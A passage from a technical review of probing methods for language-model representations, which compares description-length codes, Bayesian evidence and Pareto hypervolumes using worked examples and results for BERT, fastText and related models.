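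However, the choice of ε can change the ranking. In the example with random bits, the noisy copy never reaches a target of 0.1 bits, whereas the raw bits reach it after a little over 20 examples. With a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy reaches it immediately and has no surplus, while the raw bits have a surplus of about 9 bits. Whitney and colleagues' measure therefore depends on a stated goal instead of a dataset size, which is often arbitrary. This is an improvement when the researcher has a reason for the goal, as an engineer may. In probing, it is less clear what loss should count as encoding a part of speech.

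Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on test data, which any experiment can measure, so they don't have to choose a target. Their measure never exceeds the surplus relative to the best achievable loss, and it converges to that surplus as data become unlimited. With little data it still gives a number, even when the model is far from solving the task. They designed it to study how much a language model learns from further training, but the calculation works equally well for a probe.

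The amount of data also affects what description length mainly measures. Suppose the earlier example with four classes had 1,000 labels instead of 40, and the probes kept giving each correct label a probability of 0.9. The codes would take 179 and 186 bits. The gap would still be 7 bits, but it would fall from 22% of the shorter code to 4%. With enough data, nearly all of the code's length comes from the final probe's errors, and description length per word approaches the cross-entropy that defines usable information. Reporting the model's implied code length separately would still show how hard the rule was to learn.

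### Switching between probes

The online code still requires the researcher to choose a probe. A linear probe may predict better after 100 examples and a network after 10,000, so using either one throughout makes the code longer than necessary. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) trains several probes side by side and combines their predictions. Each probe's weight depends on how well it has predicted so far, so the combination can shift from one probe to another as data accumulate.

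Switching between probes lengthens the code, because the code must allow for many possible sequences of probes. By Li, Bornschein and Hutter's bound, a single switch between two probes over 1,000 examples adds at most about 12 bits, so the total code length falls if switching saves more than that. They applied the method to image models and found that rankings based on accuracy were inconsistent across probes, whereas their method gives each representation one score. The score still depends on which probes the researcher includes and how those probes learn.

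### Bayesian evidence

The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is another way to weigh fit against complexity. It is the probability that a model gives to the observed labels before it has learned from any of them:

evidence = the average of ∏ p(tᵢ | hᵢ) over weights drawn from the prior.

Suppose that a model with one fixed rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.7. For 20 words, its evidence is 0.7²⁰, or 10.3 bits. A second model allows 1,024 rules and considers them equally likely. Each rule predicts with certainty, and exactly one gets every word right, so this model's evidence is 1/1,024, or 10 bits, which is almost the same. With 40 words, the fixed rule needs 20.6 bits and the flexible model still needs only 10. The flexible model uses its 10 bits to identify the right rule, however many words there are, while the fixed rule's imperfect fit adds about half a bit per word.

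The evidence is closely related to both codes. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, note that it equals a product in which the model predicts each item from all the earlier ones. Taking −log₂ of the evidence therefore gives the length of an online code with blocks of one label, where each prediction averages over all weight settings according to how plausible they are so far. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes the same sum as the area under a Bayesian learning curve. The variational code satisfies

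variational length = −log₂ evidence + KL(β ‖ posterior),

where the posterior is the exact distribution of the weights given the labels. With the same prior, the variational code can therefore never be shorter than −log₂ of the evidence.

### Giving each representation its best probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) that a fair comparison should allow different probes for different representations. They treat a representation and a probe as one model that predicts a label from text. For each representation, they compute the evidence with many probes and keep the highest value.

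The probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units. For each architecture, the researchers also tuned the strength of weight decay to maximise the evidence. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, so tuning its strength sets the prior's width.

In machine learning, inductive bias is usually a property of a model and its training. Immer and colleagues instead treat it as a property of a representation and a probe together, because the pair determines which ways of labelling text are likely before training. For example, with one fixed prior on a linear probe's weights, confident predictions are more likely before training for the representation that marks nouns and verbs at ±1 than for the one that marks them at ±0.01. The pair's bias can therefore change even when the probe stays the same. This difference disappears when the researcher tunes the width of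 the prior for each representation, because a prior 100 times as wide exactly compensates for hidden states that are 100 times as small. The best evidence is then equal for both representations, so tuning removes an artefact that a fixed penalty would create.

They tested 28 tasks. Four concerned whole sentences or passages in English, and the rest covered tense, number, case, parts of speech and arc labelling in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese.

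| Task | Representation with the highest evidence |
|---|---|
| Tense | fastText |
| Case | BERT, except in Turkish |
| All word-level tasks in Turkish | fastText |
| Arc labelling | BERT in every language |
| Sentence-level tasks | T5, another transformer language model |

Turkish forms words by adding long chains of endings, and Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well on Turkish because it builds its vectors from pieces of words.

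On the word-level and arc tasks, a linear probe always had the highest evidence with random vectors but seldom did with other representations. The random vectors differed for every occurrence of a word and carried no information, so the best a probe could do was predict the most common label. Linear probes also had the highest evidence for every representation on two sentence-level tasks, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging whether one text follows from another. Immer and colleagues suspect that the probes were again mostly predicting the most common answer, because averaging the vectors of all the words had removed the useful information.

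They also report that random vectors never beat trained ones, and present this as resolving the puzzling results of earlier work. But the test was easy for trained vectors to pass, because the random vectors were uninformative. In Pimentel and colleagues' random condition, a probe could at least recognise words and memorise their usual tags. The closest equivalent here is a separate "word identity" representation, which did better than the random vectors.

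### How far to trust the evidence

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence measures how likely the prior was to produce the data, while most researchers want to know how well the trained model will predict new data. A model that predicts badly at first but learns quickly can have low evidence and still make excellent predictions after training. They therefore recommend leaving out the first terms of the product and scoring only the later predictions.

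In the example with 40 labels, leaving out the first 20 would give both representations a score of 3 bits and erase the difference that the online code was meant to detect. So Lotfi and colleagues' criticism matters less when the goal is to measure how easily a probe can learn a property than it does for Immer and colleagues, who want probing to find the best model for a task, as ordinary language processing does. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence by citing theorems under which high evidence guarantees good performance on new data, provided that the Bayesian calculation is correct.

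For neural networks the calculation is only approximate. Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which finds one good setting of the weights and fits a normal distribution around it. Lotfi and colleagues show that the resulting estimate can be far too low when many separate settings work equally well, and that it heavily penalises models with many parameters.

The first problem affects network probes. In a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units, reordering the units or flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a unit leaves the function unchanged. Every good setting of the weights therefore has 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent versions. If these are well separated, counting only one of them makes the network's code about 625 bits too long. Linear probes don't have this problem. Networks usually won despite the error, so it cannot explain their success. The penalty on parameters,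 however, could have contributed to fastText's wins over BERT, because a probe on BERT's 768-number vectors needs more weights than one on fastText's 300-number vectors.

### Can the choice of prior decide the result?

Pimentel and colleagues' more basic objection to all of these methods is that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can always "hack" to favour certain probes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that a model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

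A calculation shows how much this can matter. Representation A has eight numbers, and its probe needs a weight of 10 on one of them and 0 on the rest. Representation B has ten numbers, and its probe needs a weight of 1 on each. Suppose the labels have the same code length for both and, for simplicity, β gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.1. All the priors are normal and centred on zero. The table gives the code length of the weights.

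| Standard deviation of the prior | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0 bits | 33.3 bits |
| 10 | 48.1 bits | 59.3 bits |
| Tuned once for each representation | 41.2 bits | 33.3 bits |
| Tuned separately for each weight | 6.6 bits | 33.3 bits |

The ranking reverses with every row, although each prior is reasonable. A researcher may not notice this effect by looking at the trained probe. According to *The prior can generally only be understood in the context* (2017), the evidence can be highly sensitive to features of the prior that barely affect what the model learns. For example, making an already wide prior 100 times wider hardly changes a weight that the data determine precisely, but it adds 6.6 bits to that weight's code length. For a linear probe with 46,080 weights, this could add about 300 kilobits, more than Voita and Titov's whole variational code for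 parts of speech.

The stability experiments varied the network size and random seed but used the same kind of prior for every variational probe, so they do not directly answer this objection. The agreement between the two codes is a better answer. The online code has no explicit prior, yet it was also much longer for random tags than for real ones. Its inductive bias comes from the starting weights and the training procedure, so it would be surprising if both methods had the same arbitrary flaw. This argument works for large gaps, like the one on the embedding layer, but it is weaker when two representations have similar code lengths.

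Immer and colleagues claim that their method, unlike Pareto probing, does not depend on a complexity metric. Tuning does remove one arbitrary choice, the overall width of the prior. But they still chose normal priors centred on zero, and in their main experiments they tuned one width for each layer's weights and another for its offsets. In the table, switching from one tuned width to a separate width for each weight reverses the ranking. Immer and colleagues tried separate widths in an additional experiment on English parts of speech, where many of the linear probe's weights shrank to almost zero, but they did not repeat the full comparison of representations with separate widths.

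Allowing more freedom in the prior does not fully solve the problem either. Lotfi and colleagues note that a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution has very high evidence, because the evidence includes no penalty for choosing the prior. The missing penalty is negligible when only a few prior widths are tuned, but it may not be when every weight has its own width. Immer and colleagues have therefore moved the choice of a complexity metric into the prior, where the data determine part of it and the researcher decides the rest.

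The methods in this section differ in where their preferences come from, but all of them mainly measure bias:

| Score | Source of the preference | Effect of too little capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Variational code | The prior on the weights | The labels cost more |
| Online code | The starting weights and training procedure | The labels cost more |
| Surplus description length | The same, relative to a target loss | The score is infinite if no probe in the family reaches the target |
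| ε sample complexity | The same, up to a target loss | The score is infinite if no probe in the family reaches the target |
| Best evidence | The representation together with the probe's prior | The labels become less probable |

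## The case for reporting accuracy at every level of complexity

Description length and Bayesian evidence combine accuracy and complexity in a single score, and the choice of code or prior determines how much weight each gets. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead train many probes on each representation, from very simple to very complex, and report the best accuracy at every level of complexity. Researchers then don't have to decide in advance how complex a probe may be.

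### How a single goal can mislead

If researchers judged probes only by accuracy, a good enough probe would show how well the labels can be predicted from the sentence, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues add that looking for the most accurate probe is the same as ordinary research on building part-of-speech taggers.

Considering only simplicity causes a different problem. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, which is enough to guess the part of speech of many words. One-hot vectors encode only word identity, in the most convenient form possible, and they gave the highest accuracy in all five languages when the nuclear-norm penalty was strong. A researcher who wanted the simplest probe would have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT's representations, a conclusion that Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical.

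The set-up probably explains part of this result. The one-hot vectors were trained together with the probe, but the penalty applied only to the probe's matrix W. Multiplying every word vector by 10 and dividing W by 10 leaves all scores unchanged but reduces W's nuclear norm to a tenth. Training could therefore lower the penalty by enlarging the vectors and shrinking W. Random vectors also identify each word, but they stayed fixed during training and did far worse under the same penalty.

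With true one-hot vectors, W would have to contain the whole table of words and tags. Suppose there are 17 tags with 1,000 word types each, and W gives a word's usual tag a score of 4 and every other tag 0. Each row of W then has length 4 × √1,000, or about 126. The rows are orthogonal, so the nuclear norm is the sum of their lengths, about 2,150, which is far above 400, where Pimentel and colleagues cut off the scale for this task.

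The rank, however, can be as low as 2. If the tags lie around a circle and each word's vector points towards its usual tag, every word scores highest on that tag, however many words there are. So one-hot vectors can look very simple when measured by rank, even if every weight matters, while the same table looks complex when measured by nuclear norm.

### A frontier from four probes

A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes together form the Pareto frontier. Suppose a researcher trains four probes on one representation and measures their complexity on a scale from 0 to 10:

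| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 0.80 |
| C | 5 | 0.75 |
| D | 8 | 0.90 |

Probe C is not on the frontier, because B is simpler and more accurate. The best available accuracy is 0.50 for complexities from 1 to 3, 0.80 from 3 to 8, and 0.90 from 8 to 10. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under these steps:

0.50 × 2 + 0.80 × 5 + 0.90 × 2 = 6.8.

Dividing by the maximum complexity of 10 gives 0.68. The general term is *hypervolume* because the calculation also works with more than two goals. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes it as the volume of the union of the boxes that the Pareto optimal points create. Each box extends from one of these points to a fixed reference point, which in this example is a complexity of 10 and an accuracy of 0.

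If one representation's frontier lies above another's, its hypervolume is larger. *Hypervolume Indicator*, a web page on optimisation, notes that few summary scores have this property. But when two frontiers cross, which one has the larger hypervolume depends on the scale. Suppose a second representation reaches an accuracy of 0.77 with a probe of complexity 1, and more complex probes do no better.

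| Complexity scale | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1 to 20, logarithmic | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Every row uses the same probes. Extending the scale gives more weight to complex probes, and making it logarithmic gives more weight to simple ones. Neither change affects which probes are on the frontier or where the two frontiers cross.

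The nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues had to choose one. They used 400 for the two labelling tasks and 700 for a later parsing task. They advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves, since that would again reduce the analysis to a single number.

Later studies have often reported less than a full curve. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, trained sets of 50 probes of varying complexity to test whether language models encode very general categories, such as "biological object". Their main tables give only each set's highest selectivity and the corresponding accuracy, and the curves are in the supplementary material. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares many training runs of the Pythia models, reports a performance score and a separate measure of efficiency for its probes. This keeps the two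 goals apart but does not show what a simpler or more complex probe would have achieved.

### Training probes across the range

For part-of-speech and arc labelling, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, fastText, one-hot and random vectors in all five languages, and added RoBERTa and ALBERT, two variants of BERT, in English. They trained 50 norm-penalised and 50 rank-limited linear probes for each combination of language, task and representation, for a total of 4,400.

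Pimentel and colleagues also trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings for each combination. The networks had between zero (a linear probe) and five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, with dropout of up to 50%. They measured each network's complexity by how well it could memorise, because networks of different depths do not share a single weight matrix whose rank or norm could serve as a common scale.

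### Memorising shuffled labels

To compute the label-shuffled measure, the researchers shuffle the labels across all the words in the training data and train a new copy of the probe on the result. The probe's complexity is the copy's accuracy on this shuffled data. To draw the frontier, the researchers plot test accuracy on the real task against this score.

Pimentel and colleagues shuffle labels by token, so "dog" may be labeled a preposition in one sentence and an adverb in the next. A probe learns nothing from these labels that it could use on new text, so they score it on the training data. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead give each word type one random label, which a probe can reuse in new sentences.

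The fully shuffled measure also scrambles the order of the words before the language model processes them. A fixed word vector does not depend on the surrounding words, so scrambling matters only for contextual representations. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that comparing the two measures shows how far a kind of probe is biased towards the structure of real text. On English parsing, the networks memorised much less when the words were scrambled too. However, scrambling also changes BERT's hidden states, so the drop may reflect less distinctive hidden states as well as the probe's bias.

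The four measures, with Pimentel and colleagues' own classification, are:

| Measure | Applied to | What the horizontal axis shows | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank limit | Linear probes | Rank of W | Capacity |
| Nuclear-norm penalty | Linear probes | Nuclear norm of W | Bias |
| Label-shuffled | Networks | Training accuracy on shuffled labels | Capacity |
| Fully shuffled | Networks | Training accuracy on shuffled labels and words | Capacity |

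They specify that the shuffled measures estimate a family's capacity under particular settings. Their networks differ in dropout, which affects training but not what a network can represent, so the horizontal axis partly reflects inductive bias, as control accuracy does.

A probe's measured ability to memorise shuffled labels also depends on the representation. Suppose that "dog" occurs ten times in the training data and that its most common shuffled label appears four times. FastText gives all ten occurrences the same vector, so no probe can fit more than four of their labels. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a large network can memorise all ten. The same network therefore tends to look simpler on fastText than on BERT, which raises fastText's hypervolume if the two are equally accurate on the real task.

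With both shuffled measures, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the researcher does not have to choose where the scale ends. The measures also let researchers compare linear probes directly with networks, and require no change to how a probe is trained.

### Tasks that a lookup table nearly solves

On both labelling tasks, the frontiers for the shuffled measures were almost flat. Networks with little ability to memorise were as accurate as those with a lot, and linear probes did nearly as well as deep ones. Pimentel and colleagues tested how much of this accuracy required a representation by using their lookup table, which guesses the usual label of each word or word pair.

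If a word is new, the table guesses the most common tag overall. If a word pair is new, it falls back on one word of the pair, then on the other, and finally on the most common label overall. Its accuracies were:

| Language | Parts of speech | Arc labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 86% | 67% |
| English | 86% | 68% |
| Finnish | 87% | 63% |
| Marathi | 72% | 62% |
| Turkish | 83% | 58% |

So in four of the five languages, knowing the context can improve part-of-speech accuracy by at most 13 to 17 points over the table, and some of that gap comes from words missing from the training data. Pimentel and colleagues call such tasks "toyish" and argue that researchers should replace them with harder ones.

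They also cite the small differences between BERT and fastText as evidence that the tasks are inadequate. This part of the argument may be circular, because they assume that BERT encodes much more syntax than fastText and reject tasks that don't show it. The lookup table is better evidence, since it shows how little context the tasks require and doesn't depend on any assumption about BERT.

### Parsing whole sentences

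The harder task is dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence, meaning the word that it depends on. Pimentel and colleagues simplified an existing parser by removing the recurrent network that let it combine information across words. What remains are two small networks and a matrix. One network turns the vector of each possible head i into a new vector aᵢ, and the other turns the vector of each dependent word j into bⱼ. The score for attaching j to i is

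aᵢᵀWbⱼ,

and a softmax over all the words i turns the scores into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of words with the correct head. For the label-shuffled measure, the researchers shuffled the heads within each sentence. The hypervolumes were:

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
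| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

ALBERT scored 0.57 and RoBERTa 0.54 in English. BERT led fastText by 0.17 in English, compared with 0.04 for parts of speech under the same measure. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations encode much more syntactic knowledge than fixed vectors do.

Some of this lead may come from word order. In "the dog chased the cat", each "the" depends on a different noun. FastText gives both the same vector, so the parser must compute the same probabilities for both and will attach at least one wrongly. BERT's input includes each word's position, so its vectors can distinguish the two even if they encode no grammar beyond that. Adding word positions to the fastText vectors would have shown how much of the gap depends on syntax.

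The English results for fastText also deserve caution. FastText's hypervolume was only 0.01 higher than that of random vectors, even though fastText places similar words close together and random vectors do not. In Finnish, the difference was 0.10.

BERT trails fastText only in Marathi, scoring 0.25 against 0.27. The Marathi treebank had only 3,506 tokens in 486 sentences at its first release. BERT's longer vectors give the parser more weights to learn from those few sentences, and a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT encodes Marathi syntax.

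When Pimentel and colleagues repeated the parsing experiment with linear probes and the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again gave the best results under the strongest restrictions, despite the harder task. Linear probes were also less accurate than neural networks, which supports the claim that parsing is harder than labelling.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Immer and colleagues object that the results of Pareto probing depend on the chosen measure of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this, and describe evaluating a probe's complexity as a very open problem. With a Pareto frontier, researchers don't have to choose one level of complexity, but they still have to choose how to measure it.

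The nuclear norm covers only W, so it doesn't count the trainable weights of the one-hot vectors. But those weights can help the probe memorise shuffled labels, which raises its complexity under the label-shuffled measure. This may be why one-hot vectors scored below random ones on parsing in every language, even though both identify each word.

Other measures would order probes differently again. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reads only a set number of neurons, which are the individual numbers in a hidden state. To choose the neurons, the researchers adjusted a penalty on the absolute size of the weights until about the right number of weights were non-zero. They then trained a new probe on the neurons with those weights alone, so the final restriction is a hard limit on the number of neurons.

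Suppose one representation distinguishes nouns from verbs with a single neuron, while another spreads the same signal evenly over 768. A linear probe needs rank 1 in both cases, and the same nuclear norm if the signals are equally strong. But if complexity is measured by the number of neurons used, the probe for the second representation is 768 times as complex. Whether it should count as more complex depends on whether individual neurons have any special importance in the model.

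Comparisons can also mislead when the vectors differ in size. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), who present a toolkit for probing at many levels of complexity in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend comparing representations of the same size where possible. Shorter vectors may reach their highest accuracy at a lower complexity and so appear better than they are. This warning applies to comparisons between fastText's 300-dimensional vectors and BERT's 768-dimensional ones. They also consider a comparison more convincing when it holds across a range of complexities, which only a curve can show.

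A researcher can sometimes show that the uncertainty about complexity does not matter. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared two kinds of probe on BERT. One was a network with a single hidden layer of limited rank. The other added no hidden layer, but searched for parts of BERT to switch off so that the rest performed the task. Both probes ended in the same kind of classifier, which the complexity measure did not include.

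Cao and colleagues measured complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. Each switch takes one bit, so switching 72 whole matrices on or off takes 72 bits. The number of bits for a network weight is less clear, because it depends on the precision required, so they plotted the network probe twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight. The switching probe was more accurate than the network probe at every complexity, even at 1 bit per weight, so a more realistic bit count could only have increased its advantage.

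This is a good answer to doubts about numerical precision, but it does not address the choice of bits over other measures. Belinkov raises the harder case of methods that infer syntax from a model's attention weights without training any parameters. He suggests placing them at the low end of the complexity axis, but adds that one could also count the complexity of their parsing algorithm. The definition of a frontier does not determine which choice is right.

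Researchers can also use several axes at once. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a study of networks that learn a separate function for each connection, calculates a three-dimensional hypervolume from prediction error, the number of contributing connections and network depth. A probing study could do the same with accuracy, rank and nuclear norm. But a probe leaves the frontier only if another probe beats it on every axis, which happens less often as axes are added. More representations then stay on the frontier, making the comparison less decisive.

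## Whether rankings of representations survive a change of measure

Researchers often use probes to decide which of two representations encodes more about a property. If the answer changes with the measure of complexity, it reflects the measure as well as the representations. Pimentel and colleagues computed Pareto hypervolumes for the same vectors, tasks and languages under several measures, and they published enough results to check how often the answer changes.

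### BERT against fastText

Each table cell gives the hypervolume for BERT, then for fastText. Numbers are comparable only within a column, since each measure has its own scale.

| Task and language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Parts of speech: English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Parts of speech: Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
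| Parts of speech: Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Parts of speech: Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Arc labels: Basque | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Arc labels: English | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| Arc labels: Finnish | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Arc labels: Marathi | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
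| Arc labels: Turkish | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

For parts of speech, the ranking of fastText and BERT depends heavily on the measure. Under the nuclear norm, fastText beats BERT in three of the five languages, but under rank, BERT wins in four. The lead switches in Finnish and Basque. The largest reversal is in Marathi, where BERT leads by 0.04 under rank but trails by 0.07 under label shuffling.

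Other results hold under all three measures. BERT leads on English parts of speech, and fastText leads on Turkish ones. On arc labelling, BERT leads in 13 of the 15 comparisons and ties in the other two, and its lead in English is always at least 0.11.

Cross-entropy and Bayesian evidence, both used in other studies, also put fastText ahead of BERT on Turkish parts of speech and BERT ahead on arc labelling in every language tested. The Turkish result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one complexity measure, but it could still come from fastText's use of spelling, which suits Turkish, rather than from better encoding of grammar in general.

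Including the one-hot and random vectors gives six pairs of representations for each of the ten combinations of task and language, or 60 comparisons. The same representation wins under all three measures in 46 of them. Only two comparisons reverse between the nuclear norm and rank, so Pimentel and colleagues are right that these measures show similar trends overall. But both reversals are between BERT and fastText, the comparison that matters most to their argument about contextual representations. Ten comparisons reverse between the nuclear norm and label shuffling, and seven of those compare one-hot with random vectors.

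### How rescaling changes the nuclear norm

Doubling every number in a representation halves the size of the weights a linear probe needs. This halves the probe's nuclear norm but leaves its rank unchanged. The representation therefore looks simpler to probe under the norm, although it encodes nothing new.

The effect on the hypervolume is easy to calculate. Let a(c) be the best accuracy that a probe can reach with a norm of at most c. If the researcher multiplies the vectors by s, the best accuracy at norm c becomes a(sc). With a cap of C on the scale, the normalised hypervolume is the average height of this curve:

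average of a(sc) for c from 0 to C = average of a(c) for c from 0 to sC.

Doubling the vectors therefore has the same effect as doubling the cap. For example, suppose the best accuracy is 0.60 for norms below 100, 0.80 from 100 to 300, and 0.95 above that. With Pimentel and colleagues' cap of 400, the hypervolume is 0.79. Doubling the vectors raises it to 0.87, and halving them lowers it to 0.70.

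This could explain an odd result for RoBERTa in English:

| Task and measure | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: nuclear norm | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Parts of speech: rank | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Parts of speech: label-shuffled | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Arc labels: nuclear norm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Arc labels: rank | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Arc labels: label-shuffled | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

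ALBERT comes first in every row. RoBERTa trails BERT by 0.08 on arc labelling under the nuclear norm but ties with it under the other two measures. On parts of speech, RoBERTa also does worst relative to BERT under the nuclear norm. A gap of this size would not be surprising if the directions that separate the labels were about half as large in RoBERTa's vectors as in BERT's.

Pimentel and colleagues report no test of this explanation, and other researchers' findings about the size of RoBERTa's vectors do not settle whether it is right. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) averaged the hidden states of about 3.6 million word pieces from each of the standard English versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For nearly every word, one number in BERT's vectors and two in RoBERTa's were far larger than the rest. But a number that is large for every word does little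 to separate nouns from verbs, and a probe can ignore it or use it as a constant offset. The length of a vector is therefore a poor guide to the norm that a probe needs, which depends on how far apart words with different labels lie.

It would help to repeat the nuclear-norm experiment with standardised BERT and RoBERTa vectors. Standardising shifts and rescales each dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this correction in *All Bark and No Bite* because they found that just one to three dimensions often dominate standard measures of similarity between hidden states, and that these are not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. If RoBERTa then caught up with BERT, the original gap would have come from the scale of RoBERTa's dimensions. If it stayed behind, the labels might lie closer together in RoBERTa even relative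 to the spread of the vectors.

Differences in scale have misled researchers in a related kind of probing, where the probe receives a weighted mixture of all of a model's layers and learns the weights during training. Researchers then treat a large weight as a sign that the layer holds a lot of relevant information. An earlier study used this method on XLNet, a transformer that learned to predict words in shuffled order, and concluded that it relied heavily on its embedding layer to link expressions that refer to the same thing. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) measured the vectors of 500 word pieces at each layer and found that XLNet's embedding layer had far shorter vectors than its other layers. They argue that the large weight compensated for these short vectors. In BERT, vector lengths varied much less between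 layers.

Rank avoids the problem of scale but is not neutral between representations either. With 17 tags, a rank-5 probe has 3,900 free parameters on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors and 1,560 on fastText's 300-dimensional vectors, yet the two probes are equally complex when measured by rank. This may partly explain why BERT does better against fastText under rank than under the norm in nine of the ten rows of the first table.

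### What changes when the probe can memorise

The label-shuffled results come from networks and the others from linear probes, so a disagreement between them may be due to the type of probe as well as the measure of complexity.

One-hot and random vectors show the effect of the measure most clearly, because their only difference is that training adjusted the one-hot vectors along with the probe. The nuclear norm and rank do not count this extra freedom, and under both measures one-hot vectors score higher than random ones in all ten combinations of task and language. On English parts of speech, for example, one-hot vectors score 0.85 and random vectors 0.63 under the nuclear norm.

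Under label shuffling, one-hot vectors tie with random vectors on parts of speech in English, at 0.70, and lose in the other four languages. This measure does take account of the trainable vectors, because they help the probe to memorise. On arc labelling, one-hot vectors still win in English (0.64 to 0.61) and Finnish (0.53 to 0.50), but they lose badly in Marathi (0.28 to 0.45) and Turkish (0.30 to 0.45). These large losses are probably because small corpora and long chains of endings both leave many words that occur only once, and a trainable vector can easily store one arbitrary label for such a word.

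The reversal between BERT and fastText in Marathi may have a similar cause. Since the frontiers under label shuffling are almost flat, the hypervolume is close to

accuracy × (1 − m),

where m is the smallest share of shuffled labels that any of the probes memorised. Suppose that the probes reach an accuracy of 0.85 with one representation and 0.80 with another, but that m is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The hypervolumes are 0.51 and 0.56, so the less accurate representation wins.

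A small corpus puts BERT at a particular disadvantage under label shuffling. BERT gives each occurrence of a word a different vector, and the Marathi treebank has only about 3,500 tokens, fewer than five for each of the 768 numbers in a vector, so even a linear probe may be able to memorise many of the shuffled labels. On Marathi parts of speech, random vectors beat BERT by 0.52 to 0.50 under label shuffling. Random vectors are unlikely to encode more about Marathi grammar than BERT, which leads them by 0.16 under rank and 0.18 under the norm. The label-shuffled result more likely reflects how easy BERT's vectors are to tell apart.

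### How much weight the hypervolumes can bear

Many of the gaps are small, and the table of hypervolumes has no error bars. Values reported as 0.86 and 0.85 could differ by anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02 before rounding, so the Basque reversal may not be real. FastText's lead in Turkish is also only 0.01 under rank. The changes in Finnish and Marathi are larger, but without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the hypervolumes vary by chance.

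The label-shuffled measure probably varies the most. Only about eight of the 50 randomly drawn networks for each representation would be linear probes. The left end of the frontier depends on the one network that memorised least, so a different draw could move it.

The cap of 400 on the nuclear norm is also a problem because it affects some tasks far more than others. In Pimentel and colleagues' plots without the cap, the norms extend to at least 5,000 for English arc labelling but only to about 400 for Marathi parts of speech. The capped hypervolume therefore covers nearly the whole range in Marathi and less than a tenth of it in English. Accuracy that probes reach only above the cap does not count towards a representation's score. The rank results have no such cut-off, and this difference could also contribute to RoBERTa's lower score under the norm.

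The article's text is also hard to reconcile with the table in one place. It states that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, giving higher accuracy at any nuclear norm. If one-hot vectors alone did this, their hypervolume would be at least as large as BERT's. It is smaller in all three languages, at 0.84 against BERT's 0.85 in Basque, 0.84 against 0.86 in Finnish and 0.81 against 0.84 in Turkish.

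The claim can still be true of fastText and one-hot vectors taken together. One-hot vectors may beat BERT at low norms and fastText may beat it at higher ones, so that BERT is never the best choice. This is consistent with the table, but it is a weaker result because it compares BERT with whichever of the two does better at each norm.

### ELMo's two contextual layers

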